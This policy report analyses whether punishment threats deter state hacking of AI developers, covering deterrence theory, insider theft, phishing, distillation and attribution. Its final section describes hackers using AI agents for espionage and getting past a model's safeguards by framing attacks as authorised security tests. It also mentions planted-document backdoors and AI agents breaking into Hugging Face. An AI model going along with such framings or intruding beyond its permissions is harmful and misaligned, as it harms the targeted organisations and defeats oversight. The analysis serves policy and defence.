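# Can threats of punishment deter states from hacking AI developers and their suppliers?

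## What is deterrence, and what could a state gain by attacking an AI developer?

Deterrence means discouraging an act by making whoever is considering it expect to lose more than they gain. Police and courts try to deter burglars, and governments try to deter each other. Most of the theory dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when strategists were trying to work out what purpose nuclear weapons could serve. Scholars have since applied it to conventional war, terrorism and hacking.

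In AI, the targets are mostly companies. A few private firms, the leading ones American, build the most capable systems. They depend on an AI supply chain of chips, chipmaking tools, data centres, cloud services, software and contractors. Foreign intelligence services are interested in the firms and in every part of that chain. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted specialists from industry, government and civil society, who consistently reported that states were actively targeting American AI. They judged that the United States had made no clear commitment about how it would respond, and that an attacker could reasonably conclude the risk was acceptable.

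### Punishment, denial and defence

*Deterrence of Cyber Attacks and U.S. National Security* (Glaser, 2011) breaks an attacker's decision into four parts: the benefit of the attack, the probability of obtaining it, the penalty the defender would impose in return, and the probability that the defender would impose it. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties that outweigh the benefit. These need not resemble the attack, so a government can answer a hack with trade sanctions or criminal charges. Deterrence by denial lowers the expected benefit by convincing the attacker that the attempt will probably fail or won't be worth the effort.

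Deterrence by punishment depends on credibility, meaning how strongly the other side believes the penalty will come. A government needs both the ability and the will to carry out its threat. In *Beyond Denial*, a Stimson Center paper, Siebens and Pytlak (2025) argue that governments lack the will more often than the ability in cyberspace. They want more accountability. In the context of punishment, this means publicly identifying whoever is responsible for a forbidden act and penalizing them for it.

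Denial is easy to confuse with defence because the same measure can do both. A lock defends a house when it stops a burglar who tries the door, and it deters when a burglar sees it and walks on. Snyder (1961), in *Deterrence and Defense*, set out to bring the two ideas into one framework, and *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the American research organisation RAND, accepts that pure denial may be indistinguishable from defence in practice. The difference still matters for an AI developer, because a company that hides its security measures may stop many intruders but will discourage few from trying.

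Glaser thought denial on its own would be weak against hackers, since an attacker who loses almost nothing by failing can simply try again. Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, is more hopeful. He argues that good defences use up an attacker's time and resources, which makes attacking less attractive even if some attacks get through. Which of them is right depends on the target. Guessing passwords takes almost no effort, but breaking into a well-guarded developer may use up an expensive software flaw that nobody else knows about, even if the attack fails.

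Nye also warns against using nuclear deterrence as the model, because its aim was total prevention. Hacking is more like crime, which governments routinely deter, though imperfectly, so a threat that halves the number of thefts is still useful.

### Why model weights are worth stealing

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called model weights. The developer trains the model by running huge quantities of text and other data through it on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the numbers until the model performs well. The file is the product of the developer's spending on data, chips and research, and anyone who copies it can run the model.

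RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those figures are old, and Gekker and colleagues now describe weights as representing billions of dollars in research and development. The gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it attracts thieves. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computers to run them on and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which RAND thinks it might be possible to infer from the weights themselves. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's restrictions and monitoring.

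### Four hostile acts

Theft can mean taking a model's weights or taking research secrets, and the two leave different traces. RAND estimates that a leading model's weights take up terabytes, and a watchful company could notice a transfer of that size. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues also count training methods and evaluation results among the secrets worth protecting, and suggest that these may have strategic value beyond the weights. That seems likely over any period longer than a few months, because the developer will soon replace the stolen model, while stolen methods would still help the thief build new ones. In both cases the victim keeps the original, so nothing visibly goes missing, and no later penalty can undo the copying.

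A single act of spying on plans and people usually yields less. A foreign service might learn what a company intends to release, how many chips it has ordered, or which of its engineers is in debt. Knowing about an engineer's debts can lead to coercion, which Gekker and colleagues treat as a separate hostile act. Spies try to leave no trace, and governments that catch them seldom retaliate strongly. Siebens and Pytlak write that governments hold back because they regard espionage as a normal part of statecraft and do not want to face similar penalties for their own spying.

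Sabotaging a training run or a data centre delays a rival, though it gives the attacker no technology. The delay is worth most to a state that believes it is in a race. The obvious precedent is Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and set back the country's uranium enrichment. Most observers hold the United States and Israel responsible. Nye points out that the attack succeeded even though the centrifuges had no connection to the internet. A data centre shutdown is hard to overlook, although its cause may look like an accident. Other sabotage is harder to notice. If someone slips corrupted examples into the training data, the developer may see only that the model turned out worse than expected.

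Attackers usually compromise a supplier to achieve one of the other goals. An attacker who plants code in a product that several developers use may get into all of them, and the first company to notice may not be the one the attacker was after. Nye lists supply chains, networks and human insiders as the three main routes into a system. The most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the machines that make them from the Netherlands, so a US threat to punish an attack on a firm in either place would be extended deterrence, the protection of third parties. *What Deters and Why* finds this typically harder than self-protection, because attackers often convince themselves that a state will abandon a distant friend.

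These acts are much harder to tell apart for a company that has just found an intruder. Nye notes that malicious code planted for spying can look the same as code planted for sabotage. Siebens and Pytlak distinguish two hacking campaigns by purpose, classing Salt Typhoon as espionage and Volt Typhoon as potential sabotage. If a government threatens to punish only sabotage, it may have to wait for the damage before it can act. But few will believe a threat to punish any intrusion, because it would mean retaliating for ordinary spying.

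Visibility also matters for identifying the attacker. Glaser argued that analysts exaggerate this difficulty, because a state that attacks to extract concessions has to make its demands known. This gives AI developers little reassurance, because a thief has no demands to make, and neither does a saboteur who only wants delay. Glaser conceded that uncertainty about the culprit weakens deterrence of data theft and espionage, but thought that such acts mostly did not threaten vital security interests. That view was reasonable in 2011, but it is harder to defend if the stolen data is a frontier AI model.

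Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute concerns outsiders who do it covertly and against the provider's terms. The copier opens accounts with an AI service, sends it many questions and trains a model on the answers. Unlike a break-in, this does not involve entering the developer's systems or taking the weights. The copier gets an imitation of some of the original's abilities, and still needs chips, engineers and usually a model of its own to start from. Gekker and colleagues list distillation attacks among the vulnerabilities peculiar to AI, whereas RAND leaves the misuse of legitimate access out of its study of stolen weights. The provider can notice distillation more easily than a quiet theft, because every question passes through its machines, even if it cannot tell who is behind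 the accounts.

### The deterrence condition

Glaser's four parts come down to a comparison between what an attacker expects to gain and what it expects to pay. For hacking it helps to split the probability of punishment into three steps. The victim has to detect the attack. The government then has to manage attribution, that is, work out who carried out the attack and which state, if any, stood behind it. Finally it has to follow through. A threat deters an attack when:

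*expected gain < chance of detection × chance of correct attribution × chance of follow-through × penalty*

The expected gain is the value of success multiplied by the chance of success. Each chance on the right-hand side is conditional on the previous step having happened, and every figure is the attacker's estimate. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Case | Expected gain | Detection | Attribution | Follow-through | Penalty | Expected penalty | Result |
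|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 4.5 | Attack |
| Certain follow-through | 10 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 30 | 9 | Attack |
| Certain follow-through and better attribution | 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 30 | 10.5 | No attack |
| Starting point with better defences | 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | 4.5 | No attack |

In the starting case, the attacker is sure to succeed and gain 10, and the penalty is 30. The chances of the three steps needed for punishment multiply to only 0.15, so the expected penalty is 4.5 and the attacker still expects to gain. If the government were certain to follow through, the expected penalty would double to 9, which is still less than the gain. The government would also have to raise the chance of attribution to 0.7 to deter the attack. In general, when the penalty is three times the gain, the product of the three chances must exceed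 one third. If the chances are equal, each must be about 0.7. A government that is good at two steps but poor at the third can easily fall short.

Better defences can also help deter the attack. Suppose the threat stays as weak as it was at the start, but security improvements cut the attack's chance of success to 0.4. The expected gain falls to 4, which is less than 4.5, so defence and threat together deter the attack. Neither would be enough alone. Without a penalty, a 40 per cent chance at a prize of 10 is still worth taking if the state spends nothing on the attempt, which is Glaser's reason for combining the two.

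This result depends on the government punishing failed attempts as severely as successful ones. If it punishes only successful thefts, the expected penalty falls with the chance of success, from 4.5 to 1.8, and the attacker again expects a net gain.

A government also cannot simply raise the penalty until an attack is no longer worthwhile. Libicki (2018) argues in *Expectations of Cyber Deterrence* that a reprisal must be painful enough to leave the attacker worse off, yet small enough that the attacker believes it will happen. A powerful attacker can hit back and knows that the punisher is aware of this, so it may doubt a severe threat. In the invented example, if the penalty doubles to 60 but the attacker then halves its estimate of the chance that the government will follow through to 0.25, the expected penalty stays at 4.5.

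The formula treats a 15 per cent chance of losing 30 as equal to a certain loss of 4.5, but Libicki doubts that leaders do. Those tempted by aggression tend to be optimistic about their own chances, and they can assume that an uncertain penalty will not come or will not hurt. He thinks that, of two reprisals with the same expected size, the more predictable one deters better. He was writing about punishment by cyberattack, whose effects are unusually hard to foresee, but the same problem probably applies to a sanction that may or may not be imposed. Misperception can also help the side making threats. When an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake in 1988, Iran's leaders took it for the start of an American intervention, and Libicki counts this among the important reasons why they settled their war with Iraq.

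A state is also several organisations with different interests. Nye suggests that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may have quite different ideas of an acceptable risk. He also writes that in 2009 China's army urged the government to sell dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. The central bank objected that this would be costly for China, and won. The same kind of split could decide whether a threat over AI works. The intelligence service that steals a model gets the credit, while sanctions fall on exporters and the ministries that look after them. A penalty that outweighs the gain for the country as a whole could still fail to deter the theft if the people it would hurt have no say in the operation or do not know about it.

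The gain from an attack is the hardest part to estimate, because the value of frontier weights to a government depends on how far AI advances and how much military and economic power it brings. An official who expects a useful piece of software will weigh the theft against lost trade, but one who expects AI to settle the balance of power may not be deterred by any sanction. *What Deters and Why*, a study of invasions rather than hacking, found that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter and intensely motivated ones sometimes impossible, and that fear of falling behind or losing security drives more aggression than opportunism does. States also compare an attack with their alternatives. In 1979 Soviet leaders played down the risks of invading Afghanistan because they were preoccupied with the risk of losing it. For a government considering stealing a model, the relevant gain is the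 advantage over what it could build, buy or distil instead, which grows when other routes to advanced AI close.

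## What have states done to AI developers and their suppliers so far?

As of early December 2026, no government or AI company had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen the weights of a leading model. The cases on the public record are smaller and include an engineer who copied his employer's files, a recorder hidden in a meeting room, and fraudulent emails to people who build AI or advise on AI policy.

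The table sorts these cases by how firmly the public evidence supports them. An act is confirmed if a court has ruled on it, or if investigators or the target have direct evidence, such as the fraudulent email itself. It is officially alleged if a government has made an accusation that no court has yet upheld, and suspected if the claim comes only from a security company or the press. The state's role has its own column because the evidence for it is usually weaker than the evidence that the act took place.

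| Case | The act | The state's role |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer copies AI files (indicted 2024) | Confirmed by a jury | Intended benefit to China confirmed, orders from Beijing not established |
| Phishing of people at OpenAI and elsewhere (2024) | Confirmed | China suspected |
| Phishing of US AI policy experts (2026) | Confirmed | China suspected |
| Recorder in an OpenAI meeting room (2026) | Officially alleged | No government named |
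| Covert distillation of American models | Officially alleged | White House blames entities mainly in China |
| Hacking attempts against chip companies | Reported in general terms | China suspected |
| Theft of a leading model's weights | No publicly confirmed case | None established |

### Employees who steal or listen in

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft. He took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about how Google builds and runs its AI systems, but not the weights of a finished model. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using 'largest intelligence apparatus in the world'* reports that the material included chip designs and software for training advanced models. At the time, he was secretly working with Chinese technology firms and starting his own company. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) reports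 that a Chinese AI startup had offered to make him chief technology officer around the time the copying began. The Justice Department indicted him in March 2024, and a federal jury in California convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The verdict therefore establishes that Ding intended or knew that his theft would benefit the Chinese government or its agents, but not whether any Chinese official asked for the files. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026, described the case as part of a contest between American companies and the Chinese state. The trial evidence described by Fox News suggests a more commercial motive, with Ding hoping to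 build AI systems in China and attract investors.

A threat against Beijing can restrain its intelligence officers, but it will deter an engineer who steals on his own initiative, expecting investors at home to reward him, only if Beijing decides to discourage such theft.

The second insider case has not gone to trial. In October 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI software engineer, a Saudi citizen with permanent residence in the United States. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, prosecutors allege that in late September he hid a customised recorder behind the television in a room where executives meet. Investigators reportedly found similar components when they searched his home and devices, along with photographs that looked like reconnaissance of other areas of the office. OpenAI dismissed him after the arrest.

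According to the court complaint, staff often used the room to discuss dealings with governments, commercial relationships and product plans. If the allegation is true, this was spying on the company's intentions, and perhaps not on its technology. Frudd (2026) reports in *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the incident showed "the lengths that people will go to" to catch up with American AI. Clayton was speaking about foreign espionage, but no foreign government is named as the engineer's sponsor in the reported allegations, and the engineer's nationality is not evidence of one.

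Besides these two cases, there are vaguer reports of coercion. In *America's Endangered AI*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Heiding and Inglis (2026) relay press accounts of Chinese and Russian intelligence services blackmailing technology workers or drawing them into romances, some of which led to marriage and children. Inglis, the first US national cyber director, is well placed to judge such accounts, but the essay gives no names, so the reports belong in the suspected category.

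### Fraudulent emails to researchers and policy experts

In May 2024 the security company Proofpoint reported that a Chinese-speaking group was trying to phish people at a leading American AI organisation. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to steal passwords or install malicious software. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) put the number of targets at fewer than ten. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* describes the group as linked to China and its targets as people in universities, government and private AI firms, including OpenAI employees.

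In October 2026, Proofpoint described another campaign, against people who study and shape American AI policy. It blamed a group it calls TA419, which has targeted think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the United States and Japan since at least April 2025. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked a think-tank analyst for comments on the military use of Claude, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* (2026). In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office, and then as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. Some messages invited recipients to join a nonexistent AI policy committee, and others asked them to contribute to a Senate report on export controls.

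The campaign seems to have reached fewer than ten people in a handful of organisations, according to NDTV Profit's *Chinese Hackers Posed As US AI Experts To Target Policy Researchers*, which draws on Reuters. Reuters identified one of them as Alex Engler, a former White House official, who noticed oddities in the invitation from "Parker" and checked with colleagues. The real Parker knew of one other recipient.

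Proofpoint attributed the campaign to China based on the malware, the internet infrastructure and the choice of targets. It thought the hackers aimed to learn about American policymaking more than to steal technology. That makes the campaign ordinary political espionage, which states rarely punish. It still matters to AI developers, because advance knowledge of an export control would help a government or company get around it. China's embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters about the campaign, and Beijing consistently denies conducting cyber-espionage.

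### Chipmakers, software and data centres

Spies were interested in chip companies before they were interested in AI developers. OODA Loop reports that they had targeted leading semiconductor firms across Southeast Asia and Europe. It also quotes Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, who in 2024 expected the next five years in AI to resemble the previous five in semiconductors. ITPro reports that Proofpoint regularly sees China-aligned groups target semiconductor and rare-earth companies. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, links to another Proofpoint report about such groups increasingly targeting Taiwan's chip industry.

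These statements describe a pattern but do not show which company lost what. The same is true of Feith's 2026 warning to the House Intelligence Committee in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*. Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, named two foreign companies as counterintelligence targets: TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures the most advanced chips, and ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the machines for making them. He reasoned that if Beijing cannot buy a technology, it will seek the people, designs and manufacturing knowledge behind it. This is plausible, and the two firms are obvious targets, but Feith cited no intrusion at either.

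Stolen designs may also be worth less in chipmaking than in software. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, pointed out in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026) that an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips, is hard to build even from the blueprints. Keeping it running takes decades of experience, most of it in engineers' heads. Lohn worries that this protection is weakening because companies that hand work to AI agents are recording their know-how digitally, where hackers can reach it.

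Researchers have found serious weaknesses in the software that AI developers share. In 2025 the security company Wiz discovered a flaw on an Nvidia server that could have let an intruder steal model weights or tamper with a model's answers. Heiding and Inglis say there is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before Wiz found it. States are not the only intruders at suppliers. OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

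Feith was also concerned about sabotage of data centres, though his evidence was indirect. On 22 July 2026 an ordinary fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres there to quickly move about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid to backup generators. Voltage and frequency swung across the eastern United States, but there was no blackout. Feith argued that a state able to control enough of the power equipment in data centres could cause such a swing deliberately. He added that the Chinese manufacturer Deye had remotely disabled some of its equipment abroad during a commercial dispute in 2024. The two incidents show that the method is feasible, but in neither did a state use it against an AI company.

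### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Most of the evidence concerns China. Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea alongside China as having "significant technical capability", but that is a judgment about what they could do, not what they have done. The public claims about Russia that come closest to involving AI developers are the press reports of blackmail and seduction.

Reports about Iran mostly describe it using American AI models rather than hacking their developers. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Iranian hackers had tried to use its models for phishing, malicious software and influence operations, and Frudd relays an Anthropic report that the Iranian government used the company's models to track US Navy ships. Anthropic has accused Chinese operators of similar misuse, including an operation in 2025 that used its models to attack around 30 organisations. Such misuse may harm others, but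 it is not an attack on the developer, so a threat meant to protect AI companies would not necessarily cover it.

Iran may have stronger reasons than most states to damage AI infrastructure. After American strikes on Iran began in February 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks counted more than 60 Iranian-aligned hacking groups mobilising. In March, Heiding and Inglis expected American data centres and cloud providers to be among the targets. A government already at war has much less to fear from sanctions or indictments, so punishments that might restrain China in peacetime could do little to deter Iran.

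### The July 2026 hearing

Former officials have expressed more certainty about the danger than the known cases provide. On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held an open hearing as part of a year-long review of how threats have changed since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee published the opening statements as *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Rick Crawford, the chairman, said that China and Russia had exploited gaps in domestic security and American counterintelligence. Elise Stefanik, who leads the review, wanted the United States to "go on offense" and act pre-emptively.

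Four witnesses addressed espionage and technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026):

- Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush who now runs a cybersecurity institute at Auburn University, said that China's Ministry of State Security would today be looking at the companies building frontier models. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence, since it no longer holds all the important secrets itself.
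- H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind. He blamed the long concentration on terrorism, which drew resources away from tracking Chinese efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms.
- Ben Buchanan, Joe Biden's White House adviser on AI, agreed that private companies were now among the main targets. He also criticised the Trump administration for loosening controls on chip exports and called for tougher action against smuggling.
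- Seth Jones of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that many individual US states were poorly equipped to track Chinese spying or respond to it.

The agreement between appointees of both parties carries some weight, and people who have held such posts may know of cases they cannot discuss. But their public evidence was mostly inference from China's interests and past conduct. Feith's later testimony to the same committee has the same limit. He opened with an imagined war in which China uses a frontier model stolen from an American lab, but Ding was the only thief he named in discussing the labs. His other evidence was the White House's accusation of large-scale distillation, which does not require breaking into a lab's systems.

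### Why would China steal AI?

Lohn gave a more qualified account than the July witnesses when he testified on 30 April 2026 to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He said that until recently China had only limited reasons to steal AI, and that those reasons were growing but still mixed.

Lohn attributed the change mainly to hacking. AI models had become good enough at finding software flaws to give whoever controlled them a tactical advantage. In 2025, the company XBow reported more flaws than any human on a major bug-hunting leaderboard. Anthropic's Mythos model looked stronger still, and because Anthropic had not released it to the public, Lohn thought China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The developers had also accumulated lists of thousands of unfixed flaws in other people's software. A thief who took only such a list would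 gain ways into many systems without needing the model.

Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Chen did not say that anyone had used them against China. Beijing could see stealing such a model to learn how it works as self-defence, and so may be willing to accept harsher punishment for it.

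Lohn countered that China has a different goal. American companies want, above almost all else, to build the most capable system, because they hope to reach AI that can replace much of the workforce and improve itself. Chinese companies want wide adoption, so they give away models that are cheaper to develop and good enough for many purposes. Even large American companies use these models, because they can run them on their own servers. Beijing blocks American AI services in China, and at the time of the testimony Chinese buyers had not taken up the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to sell them.

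China also has reason to distrust a stolen American model. Researchers have shown that around 250 planted documents can be enough to give a model a hidden trigger, and code that leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product. The Chinese government insists on political control over its own AI, so it may also hesitate to rely on a model with American values or sabotage built in.

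Despite these doubts, China has acquired AI technology by other routes. Lohn noted that researchers had been recruited, sometimes under pressure, that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of controlled chips, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had complained about distillation.

Much of Lohn's case for restraint concerns commercial use, so it is weaker for an intelligence service. A ministry that wants to find flaws in American software can run a stolen model on isolated computers without anyone in China building a product on it. Lohn also estimated that Chinese models had tended to trail the American leaders by about half a year. If so, a stolen model mainly saves time, and six months could matter a good deal to a hacking unit even if it matters little to a company selling chatbots. The threatened punishment therefore has to outweigh a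 gain that depends on who in China wants the model, and that gain seems to be rising for the security services.

### Three hundred known cases, and an unknown number of others

History suggests that technologies are stolen once they become valuable enough. Heiding and Inglis write that researchers at Harvard and the University of California, Berkeley, catalogued more than 300 severe incidents of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024, with semiconductor manufacturing plans and aerospace designs among the technologies at stake. In one of their examples, the Chinese firm Sinovel stole wind-turbine software from American Superconductor in 2011, costing it hundreds of millions of dollars, and later sold turbines containing the software in the United States.

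The figure works out at about ten cases a year, but the essay does not explain what counts as severe, how the researchers found their cases or how they decided that China was responsible. It says that the United States failed to protect its technology in every case, but a list of thefts naturally leaves out failed attempts. The list can show that Chinese theft has been frequent and has reached many industries, but not how often defences hold or how many thefts a threat of punishment prevented.

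The public record on AI almost certainly understates what states have done. Specialists told Gekker and colleagues of active targeting by states, but only a few cases are publicly known. This is partly because companies have little incentive to disclose breaches. Heiding and Inglis note that firms often hide them for fear of criminal investigations or regulatory penalties, and Lohn found few laws that require AI developers to disclose them. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act require some incident reporting, but only in generic terms. Governments also have reason to stay silent, since announcing that they have caught a spy may reveal how they did it.

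Some AI developers and suppliers may have been hacked without knowing it. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the two levels above it are meant to stop capable states. A company that cannot keep out a foreign intelligence service may also fail to detect one. Smaller firms are probably less able to do either. Feith complained that the US government has no systematic way to recognise when a startup has become important enough to attract spies, and sometimes finds out only because the startup has suffered an intrusion.

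The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative. Prosecutors can arrest an engineer in California but not an officer in Beijing, so insiders are overrepresented. Proofpoint sells email security, so the attacks it detects tend to be phishing. Some claims may be exaggerated too, since security companies benefit from alarm and AI developers may want government help against Chinese competitors. That is a reason to discount some of the rhetoric, but any exaggeration hardly offsets the thefts that nobody has reported.

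Deterrence is hard to measure because the public learns of only some attempts. Suppose a state makes 20 attempts a year on American AI developers and one in five becomes public, for a known total of four. The government then threatens punishment and pays for better monitoring. The threat halves the number of attempts to ten, but two in five now become public, so the known total is still four. If monitoring had improved without any fall in attempts, the known total would have doubled to eight, and the policy would have looked like a failure.

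A period with few known attacks is just as hard to interpret. If Lohn is right that China had little reason to steal AI until recently, the absence of a known theft of weights in earlier years is almost no evidence of whether it feared American retaliation. Intrusions can also fall because thieves change their methods. A company that gives up on breaking in and turns to distillation is still taking something of value.

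Better reporting would help with part of this. Lohn suggested that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to order AI developers to report breaches without waiting for a new law. Heiding and Inglis want Congress to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so that developers would have to report to CISA. They also want to make disclosure safer, and cite Singapore and Australia, which separate the teams that help hacked companies from the authorities that could penalise those companies. If the government started collecting fuller reports before it made a threat, it could compare the number of known attacks before and after.

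## Can an attack be traced to a state, and how much does doubt weaken the threat?

Even complete reporting would tell a government only that someone had broken in, not who did it. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argued that attribution doesn't deserve its reputation for being close to impossible, which comes from hackers' ability to route an attack through other people's computers in several countries. They treated attribution as a matter of degree, and as partly political, since a government chooses how much to spend on an investigation and how sure it must be before it acts. (Buchanan is the Ben Buchanan who addressed Congress in July 2026.) Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that attribution is tedious but that investigators have managed it for much of the significant activity.

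### From a computer to a government

An investigation usually starts with a technical clue, such as a program that matches known malicious software. Technicians use it to establish how the intruder got in and what they took. Analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to build a profile of the attacker, and senior officials then judge which government was responsible and why. Rid and Buchanan point out that certainty tends to fall as the investigation moves through these stages. Investigators may learn from a log file exactly which computer sent a command, but not who was paying the person using it.

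Investigators can often link one attack to another because hackers reuse servers and software to save money. Researchers were fairly sure that the makers of Stuxnet had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared code that few people could have obtained. Working hours and language can also help identify hackers. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, they said the group's infrastructure went quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. The Russian security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang in the files of another spying program, Careto. An attacker can easily fake working hours or language, so investigators use such clues mainly to support other evidence.

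Tracing an attack from a machine to a person often depends on someone's carelessness. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, was tracking a hacker who used the name "cpyy". Registration records led him to Chen Ping, who had posted photographs online. A folder labelled "office" contained pictures of military hats and of a building in Shanghai, which Hartley identified as the headquarters of a Chinese army unit.

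Without such a mistake, investigators need sources outside the hacked network. In 1998 American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into the Defense Department, NASA and several universities. A Pentagon team added intercepted communications and human sources to the digital evidence, and checked old aerial images of suspect buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The team eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable confidence, which few private companies could have done.

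Contractors make it harder to tell whether a state ordered an attack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking group, known to the FBI as QTFY, that worked for a company in Nanjing. The company's clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. Tracing an intrusion to QTFY's servers would therefore not show which client had ordered it, or whether any had. Linwei Ding's conviction also left open who, if anyone, had ordered his theft.

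Investigators may also blame a state because they expected it to be responsible. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company and assume, without good evidence, that Iran ordered the attack. An American investigator who finds a Chinese-speaking intruder at an AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming that Beijing was behind it.

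### Private firms and secret evidence

Most of the detailed public evidence comes from companies. Rid and Buchanan drew almost all their examples from company reports, and thought competition between security firms was improving those reports. A February 2013 study of a Chinese army hacking unit by the American firm Mandiant contained more technical detail than the Justice Department's indictment of five of the unit's members 15 months later. Publication can also disrupt an operation. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after publication.

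Security companies lack the intercepts and informants of an intelligence service, so the more careful ones limit their claims. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described SilkParasite, a hacking operation against governments in Central Asia, and linked it to China with medium confidence. According to Cyber Security News, Bitdefender's evidence included an overlap with malware from an earlier campaign and infrastructure associated with the state-owned operator China Unicom. Bitdefender did not name a group, because several groups may share the same tools. A government considering sanctions would probably want more evidence than this.

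A government often has more evidence than it can make public. Suppose an American agency intercepts a call in which a foreign official gives the order to steal from an AI developer. The agency may be almost certain who is responsible, but if it publishes the recording, the official will change phones and the agency will lose its source.

Rid and Buchanan contrast two American attempts to deal with this problem. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, gave a speech about Shamoon, malware that had disabled 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. A few paragraphs later he mentioned Iran's activities in cyberspace, without explicitly linking the two. The 2014 indictment named the officers and six victims and gave the times when sensitive files left the victims' networks, but it revealed few forensic details. Rid and Buchanan favour more disclosure than governments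 are used to, because it makes an accusation more credible, lets outsiders add evidence and helps other potential victims protect themselves.

How much proof a government must make public to deter attacks depends on whom it has to convince. The guilty state already knows what it did, so a private warning that shows some knowledge of the operation may be enough to worry it. Courts will want evidence, and so will allies before they join sanctions. Doubt about who was responsible may therefore rule out some penalties but not others.

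### Do AI-run attacks hide the attacker?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how hackers used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack other organisations. According to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), they got into several of about 30 targets. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence".

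The attackers had automated the hands-on work, but people still approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the choice of data to keep, according to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Lawfare. That means there are still people to hold responsible, and the timing of their decisions may reveal their working hours. Just Security notes that outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was, partly because Claude's output described stolen data and credentials that were made up. Those doubts concern the damage more than who caused it. The use of AI may have helped investigators identify the attackers, because the hackers sent their instructions through Anthropic's service, which gave the company records that the victims did not have.

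Investigators had no such help in tracing the July 2026 attack on Taiwan. The hackers used Hermes and OpenClaw, two freely available agent frameworks that coordinate AI models as they carry out long tasks. Lee writes that over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by describing the work as an authorised security test. The agents then scanned government technology suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

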